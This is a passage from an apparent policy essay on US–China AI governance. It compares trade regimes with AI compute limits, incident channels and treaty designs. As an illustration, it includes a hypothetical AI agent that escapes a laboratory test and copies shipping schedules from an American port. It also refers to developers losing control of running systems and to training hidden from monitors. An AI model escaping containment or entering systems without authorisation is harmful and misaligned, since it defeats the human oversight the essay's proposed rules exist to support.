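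Analysts agree more about practical next steps. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and adding to it gradually. He and Sheehan hoped that the November session would produce a regular, structured dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border incidents. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that incident notification, uncontrollable agents and misuse by non-state actors are the most practical places to start. On the Chinese side, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports mutual exchange on incident reports and testing methods, but warns that China would not accept a passive role in a risk-assessment system that the United States designed alone.

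American and Chinese researchers can discuss much of this at conferences without their governments. Chan still thinks the official dialogue matters, because Chinese officials know they may take part when China's leaders have approved it. The 2024 channel also had that approval, at least for one meeting.

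## Which lessons carry over to advanced AI

The AI arrangements are too new to show whether procedure alone can restrain the countries that build the most capable models. Older regimes are a guide only as far as AI resembles what they governed, and advanced AI differs from tariffs in most of the ways that determined how those regimes turned out.

### Secrecy, repair and speed

A government can't hide a tariff for long, because foreign exporters notice when their customers have to pay it, whereas a company can train a new AI model without telling outsiders. Large training runs do leave traces, since they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. But according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators in the European Union, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.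 Software that monitors the behaviour of a cloud provider's chips has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer who is disguising the work. Chips that count their own operations would be harder to evade, though Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

Secrecy makes a procedure-only regime less likely to work. WTO committees can discuss a draft food-labelling rule because everyone has the text, whereas American and Chinese officials who discuss training runs mostly have to take each other's word. But secrecy weakens limits at least as much, since a government can't enforce a ceiling on something it can't observe. Procedures that make AI development easier to observe, such as a shared register of large data centres, would therefore be useful whether or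 not limits followed.

Harm from AI can also be much harder to undo. A government can remove an illegal tariff, and until it does, its trading partner can impose one of similar value. Neither remedy works well for a dangerous model. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A country that promised to delete a dangerous model could not prove that it had kept no copy, and once a developer has published a model, nobody can recall it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, but this point doesn't depend on that view.

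A country that retaliated in kind would have to train a dangerous model of its own, which would add to the danger. It could raise tariffs instead, but Rodrik and Walt's rules would forbid retaliation in an unrelated field. Escape clauses also lose much of their appeal, because a country can end a steel tariff after one bad year, but a model trained under one of these clauses would still exist. Consultation after the event is therefore less useful, at least for the most dangerous systems. Decisions about chip licences or market access are easier to reverse, so talks about them could work about as well as talks about trade.

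Trade and AI also differ in speed. A tariff ceiling of 10% is as strict after twenty years as when governments agreed to it, so GATT's members could wait a decade between major rounds. Ansari reports that the computing power developers use to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it roughly quadruples between yearly meetings.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models what this does to a pause. Two countries stop developing stronger models but keep adding chips. If one of them secretly starts again, the chips it has added let it advance faster, and the other has less time to respond. In Gan's main example, the country that is behind would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six. A shorter warning time requires closer monitoring. After about 19 months, the catch-up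 time falls below about 6.9 months, and monitoring then costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, longer than any of these.

Gan's figures come from a scenario, not from measurements, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates. A pause that also stopped countries from adding chips should last longer.

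The speed of AI development makes a regime that meets once a year less likely to work, because its members will often be discussing last year's systems. But it also gives procedure one advantage over fixed rules, because members can put a new problem on the agenda without amending a treaty, as the WTO's technical committees do. They would still have to meet often, and officials would need the authority to act between summits.

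### Two leaders and the pursuit of primacy

Only a few countries lead in AI, and this is the one feature that clearly helps. The WTO usually needs all its members to agree, but in AI, *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an agreement among China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

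Two governments can meet often, and no third country can veto what they decide. But a two-country regime has no other members who might hear about a broken promise and trust the offender less, and it ends if either government leaves. The number of countries that matter may also grow as training gets cheaper.

The pursuit of primacy is a reason to doubt that lessons from trade carry over to AI, because two countries can both gain from lower tariffs but can't both be ahead. Rodrik and Walt think their scheme would be worth little if the great powers insisted on primacy, and Roberts and colleagues observe that governments see AI as a source of competitive advantage. Chinese and American ideas about safety also come with complaints about the contest. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report with one Chinese and one British-based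 co-lead, proposes a system centred on the UN and treats export controls as zero-sum thinking.

A government that wants to lead might accept restraint if it feared catastrophe enough. Suppose it values mutual restraint at 1, winning a race at 1.5, and either losing or a catastrophe at 0. If it has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.2, so it races. If it also believes a race has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, racing is worth 0.9, and it prefers restraint. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar calculation to argue that even a country with an 80% chance of winning might join a treaty. If it still refused, the trailing country could offer concessions.

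Talks could help here by changing what governments believe about the danger, a possibility the simple bargaining models leave out. But the talks would have to persuade both governments. If only one becomes convinced that a race is likely to end badly, the other can use that fear to demand more.

### Racing before the talks

When governments leave every limit to later talks, each has a reason to build capability first. What a country can demand in those talks depends on its disagreement point, which is how it would fare if they failed. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which applies bargaining theory to people and AI systems, notes that the disagreement point reflects what each side can do to the other as well as what each would have alone. A lead in AI could increase both for a country.

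Suppose two countries can share a gain of 10 by reaching a deal, and each would get 2 if the talks failed. Under a deal, each gets 2 plus half of the remaining 6, for a total of 5. Before the talks, either country can spend 1 on a crash programme that adds 2 to what it would get if the talks failed and subtracts 2 from what the other would get.

| | Neither builds | Only A builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|
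| If talks fail (A, B) | 2, 2 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Share of the deal (A, B) | 5, 5 | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |
| After paying for the programme (A, B) | 5, 5 | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each country does better by building, whatever the other does. So both build, and both end up worse off than if neither had. If the crash programme is itself dangerous, the real loss could be much larger than 1.

Hart and Moore's buyer had the opposite problem and invested too little, because the seller would take part of the gain. In both cases, settling some terms before anybody invests helps. A vague promise of later limits could even be worse than no promise. Barnett warns that countries that expect a ban may stockpile chips so that they can keep unmonitored AI after it takes effect. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that ending a limit on a known date creates a similar problem, because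 developers can use the last months to prepare for a restart.

It is hard to say how much of this already happens. Companies have commercial reasons to build more capable models and governments have military ones, so the prospect of talks probably adds little incentive now. It would add more if binding limits began to look likely.

Governments could reduce the incentive by agreeing at their first meeting to a standstill during negotiations. But this would also preserve the existing ranking. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so China would have a reason to refuse unless it got something in return, such as easier access to chips. The United States might then decide it was giving up too much.

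### Limits that go out of date

Negotiators who rush to set a limit may also limit the wrong thing. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would therefore fall below the limit in about two years at the slower rate, or seven months at the faster rate.

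A compute threshold can become too low or too high over time. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and Ansari cites a proposal to raise that figure to 10²⁶. The threshold has to rise as training runs grow if its purpose is to single out the largest models, but it has to fall as methods improve if its purpose is to prevent dangerous models from being built. Governments that agree on a number but not on its purpose will soon disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

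Computing thresholds may also measure the wrong kind of computing. Those that *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys all apply to training rather than inference, the computing a finished model does when it answers a question or carries out a task. Developers can get more out of a model by letting it work longer on each problem, so capability can grow without any training run crossing a threshold. Import quotas fell outside the Oslo Convention in much the same way. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that if governments control only computing power, progress will continue through better data and algorithms. It therefore proposes restricting some research too, which is much harder to check than a data centre.

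Governments could instead limit what a model can do, but they would have to rely on imperfect tests. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that tests of dangerous capabilities can't reveal failures that nobody has thought of. They prefer a limit on computing power that experts revise regularly, using broad tests to decide how much to change it.

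These objections are strong against numerical limits that members can't easily change. They are weaker against adjustable ones, like the schedules in the ozone treaties. Some other limits barely become outdated. For example, a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons means the same thing however many operations it takes to train a model.

### Two ways to write an incident channel

Precision also matters in rules that set no substantive limits. For example, a US–China incident channel could require each government only to "notify serious incidents". A more precise version would name three events: an AI system enters computers in the other country without permission, a developer loses control of a running system, or somebody steals a model's files. Each government would have to report any such event within 24 hours of learning about it, and answer within 24 hours if the other government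 asks about a suspected case.

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai discovers on Monday that one of its AI agents has escaped from a test and copied shipping schedules from an American port. The laboratory shuts the agent down and tells its government the same day. The agent has damaged nothing, and the port discovers the intrusion on Thursday.

Under the vague rule, Chinese officials can decide in good faith that the incident wasn't serious and say nothing. On Thursday, the Americans can't tell whether the laboratory has missed the escape, Chinese officials have judged it trivial, or China has attacked the port. If the Americans later learn that the officials knew on Monday, they will be angry but unable to show that China broke the agreement. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out more generally that without clear rules, verification has no benchmark for non-compliance.

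Under the precise rule, unauthorised entry counts even if it does no damage, so China has to report it by Tuesday. The Americans can compare the report with the port's records and close the security gap. If no report arrives, they can ask on Thursday and expect an answer by Friday. Refusing to answer would be a breach, and so would a false answer, if they could expose it.

The precise rule also makes silence stronger evidence of an attack. Suppose that before hearing anything, American officials think there is an 80% chance of an accident and a 20% chance of an attack, and that an attacker would never send a report. If 30% of accidents are reported under the vague rule, silence raises the probability of an attack only to 26%. If 90% are reported under the precise rule, silence raises it to 71%.

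That information is useful but could be dangerous, because more than a quarter of the silent cases would still be accidents. A laboratory might not have noticed the escape, or might have hidden it from its own government. The duty to answer questions is therefore as important as the deadline. A report doesn't prove innocence either, since an attacker could send one as cover.

Any list of three events will also miss some serious incidents, so a general clause should cover the rest, and officials should revise the list often. Governments may still hesitate to report incidents, as they do with subsidies at the WTO, because a laboratory's admission could be used to argue for sanctions. Each government could promise not to punish the other for an incident it had reported on time.

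The precise channel would still be purely procedural, like the Oslo Convention, because it wouldn't forbid laboratories from letting agents escape. *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* (Kushe and Mugdha, 2025) proposes using trade agreements to require reports of AI safety incidents and advance notice of new export controls on chips. Few agreements offer much to build on, since by October 2025 only about 2% of regional trade and digital economy agreements mentioned AI explicitly, and most of those provisions promise only best efforts.

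### Rival designs for a regime

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies, from scientific panels to organisations for emergency response. The main designs differ in how much governments would settle at the start.

Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a framework convention, with protocols added later. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, want an international organisation to certify countries' AI regulation, and member countries to restrict trade with those that fail certification. Scher and colleagues would begin with fixed limits. Roberts and colleagues would strengthen the loose network of existing institutions, which they call a regime complex. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, expects most governance agreed in advance to fail, and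 would prepare narrow deals for governments to adopt after a crisis.

| Design | What it rules out on the first day | What forces the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention (Villalobos and Maas) | A few dangerous kinds of AI, if governments can agree on them | A list of required protocols, perhaps with deadlines |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Nothing until members agree on standards, then some trade with uncertified countries | The threat of losing markets and chips |
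| Fixed limits (Scher and colleagues) | The largest training runs, big unmonitored groups of chips and some research | A council led by the United States and China, which can change the limits |
| Regime complex (Roberts and colleagues) | Nothing new | Expert advice and peer pressure |
| Prepared deals (Leicht) | Nothing | The crisis itself |

Villalobos and Maas argue that a convention could bring divided governments into one regime while they are still learning about the technology. A detailed treaty written in a hurry might be wrong, and treaties are hard to amend. Villalobos and Maas also recognise that protocols can take years to follow. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the climate convention, and the first biodiversity protocol ten years after its convention. The ozone protocol took effect within months of its convention, but governments had unusually strong reasons to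 hurry.

Villalobos and Maas want the convention itself to contain some bans, because AI might cause harm sooner than climate change, or harm that is harder to repair. One example is a ban on highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods. Companies already sell agents that work through long tasks, so governments would now find it harder to agree on such a ban. Deadlines for protocols would help only if missing them had consequences, as it does in the WTO's fishing treaty.

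Trager and colleagues have the best answer to the problem of the next step. They borrow from aviation, where the United States can bar a country's airlines if its government doesn't supervise them to international standards. An AI organisation would inspect national regulators and leave them to inspect companies, which would help protect trade secrets. To be certified, a country might also have to write restrictions on trade with uncertified countries into its own law. The restrictions would then apply automatically, and a government would have to act to avoid imposing them. This addresses the weakness in Rodrik and Walt's scheme, where each state decides for itself whether to retaliate. It also fits the ozone and tuna cases, where access to a large market mattered.

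The difficulty is getting the largest markets to join. Trager and colleagues admit that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation, and that the regime could collapse if a few key markets left. Many goods may soon have some AI in their supply chains, so a strict import ban could become almost a general embargo. The plan also leaves out military AI.

Scher and colleagues choose a low limit on training runs because nobody knows how large a run must be to become dangerous, and they think a mistake could lead to human extinction. They would also require any group of more than 16 top AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a monitored facility. These rules would give reviewers a clear standard to apply. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and they describe stages by which governments could build up to it.

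Governments might sign more readily if they knew how the limits would end. Finke examined treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. A government could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Such short notice might attract members, but it would also make the threat to leave a convenient bargaining tool.

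Roberts and colleagues think a powerful central body would be too rigid for a subject so varied and fast-changing. They prefer many institutions that share information and work towards common goals, with the OECD supplying expert evidence for now. Progress in one institution could then continue while another was stuck. Their own account also shows the weakness of this approach. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but by early 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to put the policies into practice. Such a network may spread good testing methods, but it gives the leading countries little reason to accept a burdensome restraint.

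Leicht thinks the other designs treat a political problem as a technical one. The United States wants little from other countries on AI, and verification would expose secrets that both great powers guard. Governments also change their minds about AI faster than they can negotiate. The European Union's AI Act, for example, began as a technical law on a marginal subject and almost failed once AI became politically important. Leicht notes that the Washington Naval Treaty became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need of more ships. His preferred model is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country. China and Russia supported it and Iran mostly complied, though it did not last.

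Events in 2026 partly support Leicht. China became more interested in talks after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, and the resulting dialogue is narrow. But the ozone and Stockholm cases suggest that earlier meetings can speed up a late deal. Leicht also wants governments to have proposals ready and understand the subject before a crisis, and regular talks are one way to do that.

Waiting for a crisis before tightening the rules is safest when governments can still repair the damage, as they could after a theft of shipping schedules. If the first crisis involved a dangerous model that anyone could download, copies would spread before governments could adopt even a well-prepared deal.
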